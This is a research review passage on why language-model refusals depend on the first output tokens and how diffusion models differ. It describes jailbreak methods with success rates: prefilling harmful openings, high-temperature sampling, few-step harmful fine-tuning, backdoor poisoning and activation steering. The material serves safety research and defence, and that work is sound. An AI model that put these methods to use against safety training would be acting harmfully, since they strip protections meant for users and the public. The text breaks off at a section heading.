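# Streaming classifiers, prefilling attacks and shallow refusals: which depend on left-to-right text generation

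## How left-to-right and diffusion language models produce a response

A language model is a program that takes a text prompt and produces a response. It works in tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each open position in the response, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. Most language models fill these positions strictly from left to right. A smaller and newer family, diffusion language models, works on many positions at once over a series of steps. To prevent harmful responses, developers designed several protections around left-to-right generation, and attackers have exploited the same order.

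A model that has only learned to continue text from the web will also continue a harmful request, so developers train it further. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) name two widely used methods in *A2D*: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people rate highly, and direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. The resulting answer, called a refusal, usually starts with a refusal prefix, a stock opening such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". A jailbreak is a technique for getting a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse.

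Instruction tuning makes a large difference on plain requests. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of LLaDA, a diffusion language model, on the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. The base version gave unsafe answers to 86.26% of them, while the instruction-tuned version did so for 1.29%.

### Writing from left to right

An autoregressive model writes a response y to a prompt x one token at a time, each token conditioned on all the earlier ones. Its probability for the whole response is a product over positions:

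P(y | x) = ∏ P(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything before it. For a response of three tokens, the product is P(y_1 | x) · P(y_2 | x, y_1) · P(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2). The equation is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any distribution over texts. A model is autoregressive if its network computes these factors and generates tokens in the same order. It samples y_1, appends it, samples y_2 given y_1, and continues until it produces an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the response.

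An autoregressive model generates text from left to right and never changes earlier tokens. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives one example, in which Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, was asked to evaluate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and to give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 first answered −1, then correctly calculated −25, but it could only append a correction because it could not change its first answer.

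A left-to-right model therefore also writes a response in reading order. As Wang and colleagues put it, the first tokens it generates are the first tokens of the response. At every step the opening is finished and nothing follows it, so a program can read and judge the opening before the rest exists. If someone other than the model supplies the opening, it enters every later factor as part of y_<t, just as if the model had written it. Because the earlier text is final, the model can also store its intermediate results for that text in a key-value cache and reuse them for each new token.

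### Filling in a masked response

Diffusion language models learn to repair damaged text. In masked diffusion, the form that LLaDA uses, the damage consists of masks. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA by taking a text, drawing a number λ evenly between 0 and 1, and replacing each token, independently of the others, with a mask symbol with probability λ. The network then had to predict the original tokens behind the masks. For a prompt x, a response y and a masked copy ỹ of that response, the training loss is

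Loss(θ) = −E [ (1/λ) · Σ_i 1(ỹ_i = mask) · log p_θ(y_i | x, ỹ) ]

where θ stands for the weights of the network and E for the average over training examples, values of λ and random masks. The indicator 1(ỹ_i = mask) equals 1 at masked positions and 0 elsewhere, so visible tokens add nothing. The factor 1/λ makes up for the varying number of masks: a copy with a tenth of its tokens masked contributes about a tenth as many terms as a fully masked one, and each term counts ten times as much. With this weighting the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the text, which is the quantity that autoregressive training minimises directly.

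The network uses the text on both sides of a gap. Nie and colleagues point out that training with this loss is equivalent to training one autoregressive model on every possible order of the positions and averaging over those orders. The objective therefore doesn't favour starting at the beginning.

A masked diffusion language model starts a response from a row of masks whose length the operator sets beforehand. In each denoising step, the network reads the prompt and the current row and predicts a token for every masked position. The decoder keeps the predicted tokens at some of these positions and discards the rest, leaving those positions masked. The next step starts from the updated row, which contains more text, and the steps repeat until no masks remain.

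A schedule determines how many tokens each step commits. To lower the masked share of the row from λ to λ′, a step leaves a fraction λ′/λ of the masked positions masked. With eight positions and four steps, the masked share falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and finally 0. Six of the eight positions stay masked after the first step and four of those six after the second, so each step commits two tokens.

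The decoder must also choose which positions to commit. In principle the choice should be random, to match the random masks used in training. Nie and colleagues got better results by committing the most confident predictions, those whose top token has the highest probability. With this rule, the base version of LLaDA solved 64.7% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 52.3% with random choice. Another rule commits first the positions with low entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, decoders that committed tokens only at the frontier, where the finished text on the left ends, beat decoders that committed confident tokens anywhere in the window by 3 to 46 points, depending on the comparison. Committing one token per step instead of several changed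 accuracy by at most two points.

When a diffusion model chooses several tokens in the same step, each choice depends on the sequence before that step and not on the other new tokens, so two of them can be incompatible.

In this invented example, both models produce the same eight-token refusal, "Sorry, I cannot help with that." The autoregressive model takes eight steps, while the masked diffusion model takes four and commits two tokens in each. A square marks a masked position.

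| After step | Autoregressive model | Masked diffusion model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (nothing) | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | Sorry | Sorry □ □ cannot □ □ □ □ |
| 2 | Sorry , | Sorry □ I cannot □ □ □ . |
| 3 | Sorry , I | Sorry , I cannot help □ □ . |
| 4 | Sorry , I cannot | Sorry , I cannot help with that . |
| 5 | Sorry , I cannot help | (finished) |
| 6 | Sorry , I cannot help with | |
| 7 | Sorry , I cannot help with that | |
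| 8 | Sorry , I cannot help with that . | |

After two steps, the autoregressive model has produced the first two tokens of its response. The diffusion model has produced four tokens, including the final full stop, with gaps between them, and the tokens that fill those gaps have to fit around the existing ones. At step 1 it also predicted a token for the fifth position, perhaps "help" or "assist", but it did not keep that prediction, so it does not appear in the row.

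### Tokens that stay and tokens that can change

LLaDA keeps a token once it has committed it. The decoder treats that token's confidence as 1, so the token is never among the uncertain predictions that the decoder turns back into masks. Nie and colleagues call this "remasking", a term that can mislead because only predictions from the current step are remasked.

DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, is a uniform-state diffusion model. *One Block Ahead* (2026) distinguishes masked diffusion, which reveals each position once, from uniform-state diffusion, which corrupts text by swapping in other tokens from the vocabulary. DiffusionGemma starts with 256 random tokens, so every position holds a real token from the beginning. At each step, the network predicts all 256 positions. The sampler accepts predictions in order of increasing entropy until it has used up a small entropy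 budget, then fills all other positions with new random tokens. It can replace an accepted token at a later step. The process stops when the predictions are confident on average and the most likely tokens have not changed between two consecutive steps, or after 48 steps. It takes about 12 steps on average.

On the arithmetic problem where Gemma 4 made a mistake, DiffusionGemma also initially favored −1. It changed to −15 at the next step and settled on −25, the correct answer, within five steps. The finished response shows only the correct answer.

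*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes two channels that carry information from one step to the next. One is the visible row of tokens. The other, self-conditioning, feeds a weighted blend of the likely tokens at each position back into the network, so a candidate token can influence the next step even if it never appeared in the row.

DiffusionGemma sometimes reopens a position after accepting a token there. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) logged 600 of the model's responses and found 4,524 such cases, along with a partial tendency to fill in text from left to right. The average was 7.5 cases per response, but the median was 2, and 220 responses had none. A minority of responses therefore accounts for much of the overwriting, but it is still common enough to matter to anyone who inspects a half-finished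 response.

### Block decoding

*One Block Ahead* explains that a model that denoises its whole response at once cannot reuse a key-value cache, because every position attends to every other, and cannot vary the length of its output. The usual compromise is block decoding, which divides the response into consecutive blocks, denoises the tokens within each block, and generates the blocks from left to right. DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256 tokens. It freezes each finished block, adds it to the prompt as context, and starts the next block from new noise, until an end-of-sequence token appears. With blocks of four tokens, the diffusion model in the table would have had to complete "Sorry, I cannot" before committing any tokens to the right of it.

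LLaDA's chat version needs blocks for another reason. During its fine-tuning, Nie and colleagues padded short responses with end-of-sequence tokens and trained the model to predict the padding too. This taught the model to control the length of its answers, but it also led the model to produce far too many end-of-sequence tokens when choosing by confidence alone. Accuracy on GSM8K was 12.9% without blocks and 73.8% with blocks of 32 tokens. Blocks made almost no difference for the base version (64.7% against 64.4%), which had not seen such padding.

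Any experiment on these models should therefore report the block length. Nie and colleagues used blocks of 8 tokens for GSM8K, which is much closer to left-to-right generation than the single block of 256 they used for another mathematics benchmark. In DiffusionGemma, a typical refusal of a sentence or two fits inside the first block, where the decoder imposes no left-to-right order.

### The models and how widely they are in use

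Five diffusion language models recur in the research on safety or in the public discussion of the technique:

- LLaDA (February 2025), from Renmin University of China and Ant Group, has 8 billion parameters and learned masked diffusion from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens.
- Dream 7B is a masked model from the University of Hong Kong and Huawei. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, started from the weights of the autoregressive model Qwen2.5 instead of from scratch.
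- MMaDA, which Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MMaDA*, built on LLaDA, applies one masked loss to both text and images and writes its text block by block.
- Gemini Diffusion was a brief Google experiment of May 2025. Willison (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, clocked the preview at 857 tokens per second and noted that Google made no further announcements about it.
- DiffusionGemma is the successor, with 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active at a time. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, announced it on 10 June 2026 as an "experimental open model".

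Autoregressive models still dominate in late 2026, although diffusion already works for tasks where delay matters. Engels and colleagues describe most frontier systems of mid-2026 as autoregressive, and the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, from August, describes the field as a whole in the same way. Diffusion's advantage is speed. Serving one user on one graphics processor, DiffusionGemma produced 1,479 tokens per second, against 303 for Gemma 4 in its fastest configuration, but the advantage in total throughput disappears at around 32 simultaneous requests. DiffusionGemma's quality is also lower; it scored 73.2 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, against 82.3 for Gemma 4. Inception Labs offers a commercial diffusion model, Mercury 2, through an online interface, and outside developers have adapted DiffusionGemma for speech recognition and for drafting radiology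 reports.

Google made DiffusionGemma by fine-tuning Gemma 4, and the resulting weights can still be used to generate text from left to right, which makes the model useful for comparisons. Its left-to-right scores are mostly between those of its diffusion mode and those of Gemma 4.

### How researchers count a successful attack

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack yields a response that a judge labels harmful. The judge is nearly always a program, because the tests produce too many responses for people to read.

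A keyword judge searches the response for refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. This takes little compute and anyone can reproduce it, but it checks wording, not content. A model judge is a second language model that reads the response and classifies it. Wang and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B. In their data, 97.44% of LLaDA's safe answers to StrongREJECT requests followed the stock refusal pattern, compared with 84.66% under DIJA, a jailbreak designed for diffusion models. A keyword judge that searched only for the stock pattern would therefore have counted about 15 in every 100 safe answers under DIJA as successful attacks. It would have erred most in the attack condition, the one of interest.

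Wang and colleagues show a response that opens with a standard apology but later gives instructions for violence. A safety-trained diffusion model produced it after the researchers fixed a compliant phrase in the row before denoising began. A keyword judge would make the opposite mistake here and count the response as a refusal. An autoregressive model can also change course after an apology, but a diffusion model can produce the apology and the instructions during the same steps, so the opening is weaker evidence about the rest.

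Results depend on the model judge's threshold and what it fails to detect, as well as on the choice of requests. Jeung and colleagues report a rate of 14.6% with no attack for the same LLaDA chat model that scored 1.29% in the StrongREJECT test. Comparisons within one paper, where the requests and judge stay the same, are more reliable than comparisons between papers.

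## Why refusals depend on the first few output tokens

An autoregressive model generates the opening of a refusal first. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training acts mostly on that opening and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was. They called this shallow alignment. The superficial alignment hypothesis of 2023 had already held that further training mainly changes the format of a model's answers. Other researchers had noticed that a chat model and its base model, the version before instruction and safety training, differ less and less as a response grows longer. Qi and colleagues tied the effect to safety and used it to explain several attacks that had seemed unrelated.

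### A refusal prefix makes a base model look safe

The test set, HEx-PHI, contains 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. Google's Gemma 7B opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

This uniformity might just be a habit of phrasing. To test whether the opening affects what follows, the researchers had the base versions of both models continue responses that began with a refusal prefix. The table shows the share of responses that the judge counted as harmful.

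| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When given the first five words of a refusal, the Gemma base model produced fewer harmful responses than the safety-trained Gemma did without them (2.1%). The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who say they cannot do something rarely go on to do it. Supplying only an apology worked less well, since a writer can apologise and then help anyway.

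A training process that only made the refusal prefix more likely would therefore score almost as well on a safety test as one that changed the model throughout. Qi and colleagues examined token probabilities to find out whether real training works this way.

### Measuring the depth of safety training

The KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same vocabulary. For a prompt x and a fixed response y, its value at position k is

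D_k = Σ_v P_trained(v | x, y_<k) · log [ P_trained(v | x, y_<k) / P_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the trained model favours tokens that the base model considers unlikely. Suppose only two tokens matter. If the trained model gives "I" a probability of 0.98 and "Sure" 0.02, while the base model gives them 0.20 and 0.80, then D_k is about 1.48 with natural logarithms. If the trained model has 0.50 and 0.50 and the base model 0.45 and 0.55, it is about 0.005.

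For y, Qi and colleagues used harmful answers that a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had given to the 330 instructions. The value at position 20 therefore compares the two models after 19 tokens of a harmful answer. A model with thorough safety training should break off at that point and a base model should not, so the divergence should still be large. In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

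### The limiting case

An extreme example shows how a model can pass every ordinary test and still have this gap. Let h be a harmful response, h_1 its first token and h_>1 everything after that. By the chain rule,

P(h | x) = P(h_1 | x) · P(h_>1 | x, h_1)

Suppose training has reduced P(h_1 | x) to 0 but left P(h_>1 | x, h_1) at 1. The product is 0, so the model never produces the harmful response on its own, but it always completes the response if h_1 is already in place. If the factors are instead 0.001 and 0.9, a tester who samples responses will see this one about once in 1,100 attempts, while someone who can supply the first token will see it nine times out of ten. Closing this gap would require P(h_>k | x, h_≤k) to be low at every depth k, or at least up to a large k.

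In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the harmful opening of the model's response directly. This raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from near zero to over 50%. Other attackers optimise a string of text in the prompt until the model is likely to generate an agreeable opening itself.

Random sampling can also get past a refusal. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often, and one unlikely token at the start may be enough. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this in seven models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 12B. They collected the prompts that each model refused when it always took its most probable token. At a temperature of 2.0, the models still refused these prompts 91.9% of the time on average. With ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, yielded at least one coherent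 answer that was not a refusal. Some of those answers may be harmless, since the prompts included innocent ones that the models had refused by mistake.

Their remedy relies on the stock openings. Before sampling, the program generates a short response from the most probable tokens and compares its beginning with a list of known refusal prefixes. If the beginning stays compatible with a prefix on the list, the program returns that refusal. Otherwise, it discards the response and samples normally. This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3%, so the stock opening is still a reliable sign of a refusal in models from 2026, although that alone doesn't establish how deep their training goes.

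### Why training leaves the gap

Qi and colleagues attribute the dependence on early tokens to the text that models are trained on. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates responses written by people, and nobody naturally writes three sentences of a harmful answer and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on responses that the model itself produces. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces harmful openings, so what would have come after them is almost never penalised. Qi, Qiu and colleagues report in *Shallow Preference Signals* that in preference data, too, the difference between the preferred and rejected responses often lies in the early tokens.

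*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves a formal version of the point about reinforcement learning. It considers training that minimizes the sum of the expected harm of the model's responses and the KL divergence from the base model. Let e_t be the harm of the finished response, averaged over the model's possible continuations of the first t tokens. The harm term's contribution to the gradient at position t equals the covariance between e_t and the gradient of log P(y_t | y_<t). In other words, training adjusts the choice of a token only to the extent that the choice changes how harmful the response is likely to become.

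Suppose a model begins half its responses with "I" and then refuses, and begins the other half with "Sure" and then complies. Expected harm is 0.5 before the first token, then stays at 0 after "I" or 1 after "Sure". All of the training pressure to reduce harm therefore falls on the first position, while the KL penalty keeps later positions matched to the base model. Young calls the point after which harm no longer changes the harm horizon, and concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to the standard objective, so more data or longer training would not deepen it.

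This conclusion depends on the premise that the opening of a response settles how harmful it is. Young also assumes a fixed, known measure of harm, whereas real training relies on a reward model that can be wrong. Young notes that the meaning of a response may commit it to a harmful answer before or after any particular token. The simplest version of the theorem also assumes that each position has its own parameters. A transformer, the network behind nearly all these models, uses the same parameters at every position, so changes made for the opening also affect later positions. Young shows that beyond the horizon these effects are uncorrelated with harm.

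For supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation, based on the base model's skill at continuing text. Ordinary next-token training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so a token with p = 0.05 gets 95 times the push of one with p = 0.99. The base model gives "I cannot" a low probability as a reply to a harmful request, but after those words it can predict the rest of a refusal fairly well. Training on refusals therefore changes its predictions for the opening much more than for the rest.

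Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that the probability of the next token approaches 1 as a response goes on. They tested this on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose steeply after the first positions and then levelled off, for both kinds of response. They argue that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, and they present the measurement as a softer version of the assumption. However, the proof bounds how much training can change the output probabilities at late positions, and at a next-token probability of 0.5 the bound is so loose that every model satisfies it. The measurement supports a tendency for learning to concentrate at the start, but the theorem's near-total concentration remains an idealisation.

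Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that the sequential loss makes refusals depend on the first few tokens. In their account, early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters behind them receive contributions from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term. This account is harder to assess because the weights are shared across positions and because it should hold for any text, not only refusals.

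### Why a few fine-tuning steps undo refusals

If a refusal depends on the first few output tokens, training the model to change those tokens should remove it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers, in batches of 64. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

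During retraining, the loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so the least likely tokens produce the largest loss. If safety training has lowered the probability of a harmful opening token to 0.001, its loss is about 6.9. A later token that safety training left at a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7. Losses measured at each token position followed this pattern, with much higher losses and much larger gradients at the first few positions. After a few training steps, the model's predictions had also moved furthest from the original model's at those positions. The new training therefore mostly changes the opening, and the model has no other safeguard later in the response.

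To test this explanation, the researchers made the opening harder to change. Their constrained objective multiplies the ordinary gradient for each token by a weight,

w_t = 2 / (1 + r_t^β_t)

where r_t is the token's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original safety-trained model. The constant β_t sets how tight the constraint is at position t. At the start r_t is 1 and the weight is 1, so training begins normally. When a token has become ten times as likely as it was, the weight falls to about 0.02 with β_t = 2, but only to 0.89 with β_t = 0.1. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all the others. The later tokens could thus change almost freely.

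The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning with the standard and the constrained objective. Identity shifting trains a model to regard itself as an absolutely obedient agent. Backdoor poisoning trains it to answer harmful requests only if they contain a trigger, and the backdoor figures are for requests with the trigger. The last two rows are for fine-tuning on the harmless tasks of summarising dialogues and writing database queries.

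| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, standard | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, standard | Gemma, constrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor poisoning | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

Protecting the first five output tokens during fine-tuning preserved most of the refusals, which is good evidence that the refusals depended on those tokens. The method had little effect on harmless tasks. Llama-2's summaries scored 50.1 instead of 51.7, although its accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems fell further, from 41.7% to 37.4%. The defence suits a company that sells fine-tuning through its own interface and controls the training, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune with the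 standard objective instead.

Refusals are still easy to remove by fine-tuning. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) describes alignment as still often fragile under later fine-tuning. It finds that some existing explanations rely on the geometry of the gradients and others on a shift in the distribution of outputs, so the explanation based on token position is one of several.

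### Newer models

The original measurements come from two small, older models. Later work finds the same pattern in newer models, with some qualifications. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the first refusal token usually falls within the first 20 tokens of the output, and describes the early tokens as the main target of nearly all recent jailbreaks. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that models as recent as OpenAI's gpt-oss refused almost all harmful requests at the start of a response, but fewer than 10% once the response already contained 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 also mostly complied, but only after more tokens of the harmful answer.

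Zhang and colleagues also inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful responses, and trained a linear classifier on the network's activations at that marker. The classifier distinguished harmful from harmless responses with over 99.5% accuracy across model families. The same kind of classifier did considerably worse on the activations at the last token the model had written. This suggests that alignment is shallow in how models behave, because they still have information about harm deep into a response but make little use of it during ordinary generation.

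Other evidence suggests that safety training affects more than the opening of a response. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers disabled refusal inside the network and also prefilled the response. Versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo with full safety training still gave far fewer harmful responses, without refusing outright. Mistral-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, either gave harmful responses or lost much of its general ability. The paper concludes that safety training first installs a refusal gate and also reorganises how the network encodes harmfulness. This fits poorly with a strict reading of Young's theorem, under which changes late in a response have nothing to do with harm. However, the theorem averages over responses the model itself would write, which almost never include a prefilled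 harmful answer.

The weakness also extends beyond the first few tokens. Lyu and colleagues let Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B begin with a proper refusal, sometimes a long one, and then placed a short harmful passage after it. Both models produced harmful responses in more than three quarters of cases. Their continuations followed the most recent words despite the intact refusal, as one would expect of models that have learned to extend whatever text they are given. Protecting a longer opening would not be enough to prevent this.

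### Refusals in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Its first output tokens therefore no longer begin the reply to the user, and a refusal can form at any point before that reply.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the point at which refusal is determined in four open models. They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers for each chain. An automatic evaluator scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the outcome were determined before the reasoning began, scores would vary no more between chains than within one. In all four models, scores varied substantially less when the chain was fixed. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B they then varied almost not at all, with an average standard deviation of 0.003.

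The researchers then cut each chain of thought off after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model's outputs, the first sentence often settled whether the model would comply. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome was settled gradually. The experiment used 32 prompts per model, all ones where the chain of thought was known to determine whether the model complied, so the results are weak evidence about flatly harmful requests that a model always refuses. The two models also differ in size, so training may not fully explain the difference between them.

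The last tokens before the answer can matter just as much. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate climbed during the chain of thought and stayed high, then dropped abruptly at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning, and the models complied with requests they had identified as harmful. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on safety tests, showed little or no drop. Disabling about 3% of the attention heads, the units that carry information from one position to another, reduced attack success rates in the poorly aligned models to below 10%.

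Refusal seems to depend on both the written chain of thought and the activations. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) pushed the activations of the same distilled Llama model towards compliance. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original chain of thought, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote a new one under the same push. A chain of thought that leans towards refusal therefore makes the refusal harder to reverse, and by the same logic, one that leans towards compliance makes refusal less likely.

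Training can also deliberately move the critical point. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and then a decision token before it replies. The KL divergence between the models with and without safety training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Safety still depends on a short stretch of text, because overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that their divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and very low on general ones.

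High divergence late in a response is weaker evidence of depth than it looks. Because the same weights are used at every token position, Young expects some late divergence even in a shallow model, without the model being any better at returning to a refusal. A direct test is to place harmful text of a given length in the response and measure how often the model then refuses.

### What comes from generation order and what from training data

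Several parts of this account would hold for any model trained on the same data, regardless of the order in which it generates text. The stock phrases come from the training examples, as does the absence of refusals that begin midway. The clearest evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who changed the data but kept left-to-right generation. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on responses that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal, and the KL divergence rose at later positions. Shallow alignment is therefore not inevitable in left-to-right models, although generating text in that order makes it easy.

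Generation order determines where the weak point lies. In an autoregressive model, a harmful opening stays in place and influences everything after it. The algebra of the limiting case is more general. For any set of positions S,

P(h | x) = P(h_S | x) · P(rest of h | x, h_S)

and the first factor can be tiny while the second is large. In a left-to-right model, S has to be an unbroken stretch from the beginning. A model that can fill gaps allows S to lie anywhere.

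Young's argument requires tokens to be generated in some order, but not necessarily from left to right. For a masked diffusion model, one can repeat the derivation using the order in which the model commits tokens, and the harm horizon then becomes a number of denoising steps instead of a distance from the start of the text. The argument of Lyu and colleagues changes more. Masked training hides tokens at random, so the network also learns to predict "I cannot" from the end of a refusal, and the opening is no longer the part from which it learns most. The informative training examples are now those with nearly every token masked, which correspond to the earliest denoising steps, whichever positions those steps fill.

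## Prefilling attacks and training models to recover from them

Without prefilling, an autoregressive model draws its first token from P(· | x). If someone else supplies the first k tokens, written ŷ_1 to ŷ_k, the first token that the model chooses is

y_{k+1} ~ P(· | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k)

The weights and the request stay the same, but the model no longer samples the opening tokens, where safety training has its largest effect.

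### Why models continue a harmful opening

A prefilled opening can stop a model from refusing a harmful request even though the model's activations still show that the request is harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested this on small open models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short agreeable opening cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%. For the harmful requests that the model complied with, a linear classifier that read the activations at the last prompt token still gave an average harm score of 0.975 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. Prefilling cannot change these activations, because activations at the prompt tokens of a left-to-right transformer don't depend on later text.

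Kwon then added this harm signal back into the activations over a short window of the response, made up of the prefilled tokens and the next 18. Adding it over just the first half of the window restored refusal in 42% of cases, about as many as adding it over the whole window. Adding it over just the second half restored refusal in only 6%, even at double strength. A random signal of the same size restored refusal in about 14% of cases in a similar test, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the activations.

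In another experiment, Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the response to the prefilled words. In a base model with no safety training, this cut the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere made no difference. Kwon concludes that the model follows the prefilled opening mainly because it has learned to continue text, and that the attack doesn't need to switch off any safety mechanism. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' account of shallow alignment. Most of the evidence comes from models with under 4 billion parameters, although the prefilled opening also cut refusals from 100% to 15% in a model with 14 billion.

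Prefilling does not affect a filter that reads only the request. A classifier that reads the model's own prompt activations is also unaffected, but only if attention runs left to right. In a diffusion model such as LLaDA, every position attends to every other, so text in the response can change the prompt's activations.

### Who can prefill a response

Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can choose the first tokens of its response with very little code. Some companies also let customers submit a partly written response through their APIs.

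Anthropic's earlier documentation recommended prefilling Claude's response with an opening curly bracket to make it return only JSON, a data format that other programs can read. Customers could also use prefilling to skip introductory phrases or to keep Claude in character during role play. Prefilling did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.

Anthropic has since removed prefilling from its newer models. According to its *Prompting best practices*, Claude Mythos Preview and models from Claude 4.6 onwards return an error if the last message is a partly written response. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms this for those two models. Earlier models still accept prefilling, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is still on Anthropic's list of current models.

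Anthropic's stated reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefilling unnecessary. It doesn't mention attacks, although its list of former uses includes getting around unnecessary refusals. For fixed formats, it now offers a feature that constrains the output to a given structure. To resume an interrupted response, it advises customers to paste the old text into a new message and ask Claude to continue. The old text is then part of the prompt x, and Claude itself chooses the first token of the new response, where safety training is strongest.

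### From priming attacks to long prefills

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) traces prefilling attacks, also known as priming attacks, to Vega and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that simple prefilled openings worked on early open models. In 2024 other researchers combined prefilling with optimised prompts, and in 2025 some used a second language model to write the openings. Most of this work tested only a few models and a few kinds of opening.

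Qi and colleagues measured how the length of the prefill affected attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the openings of the harmful answers from their KL divergence measurements. The attack success rate rose from near zero without prefilling to 42.1% with 5 tokens and 57.0% with 40, so most of the increase came from the first five. Prefilling 40 tokens raised the chat model's rate most of the way to that of the base model, which has no safety training and had a rate of 68.6% without prefilling. The researchers left out the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and omitting it generally makes the attack more successful.

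Zhang and colleagues used harmful answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens, which allowed much longer prefills. With 100 tokens prefilled, Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions.

### Optimised prompts aim at the same opening

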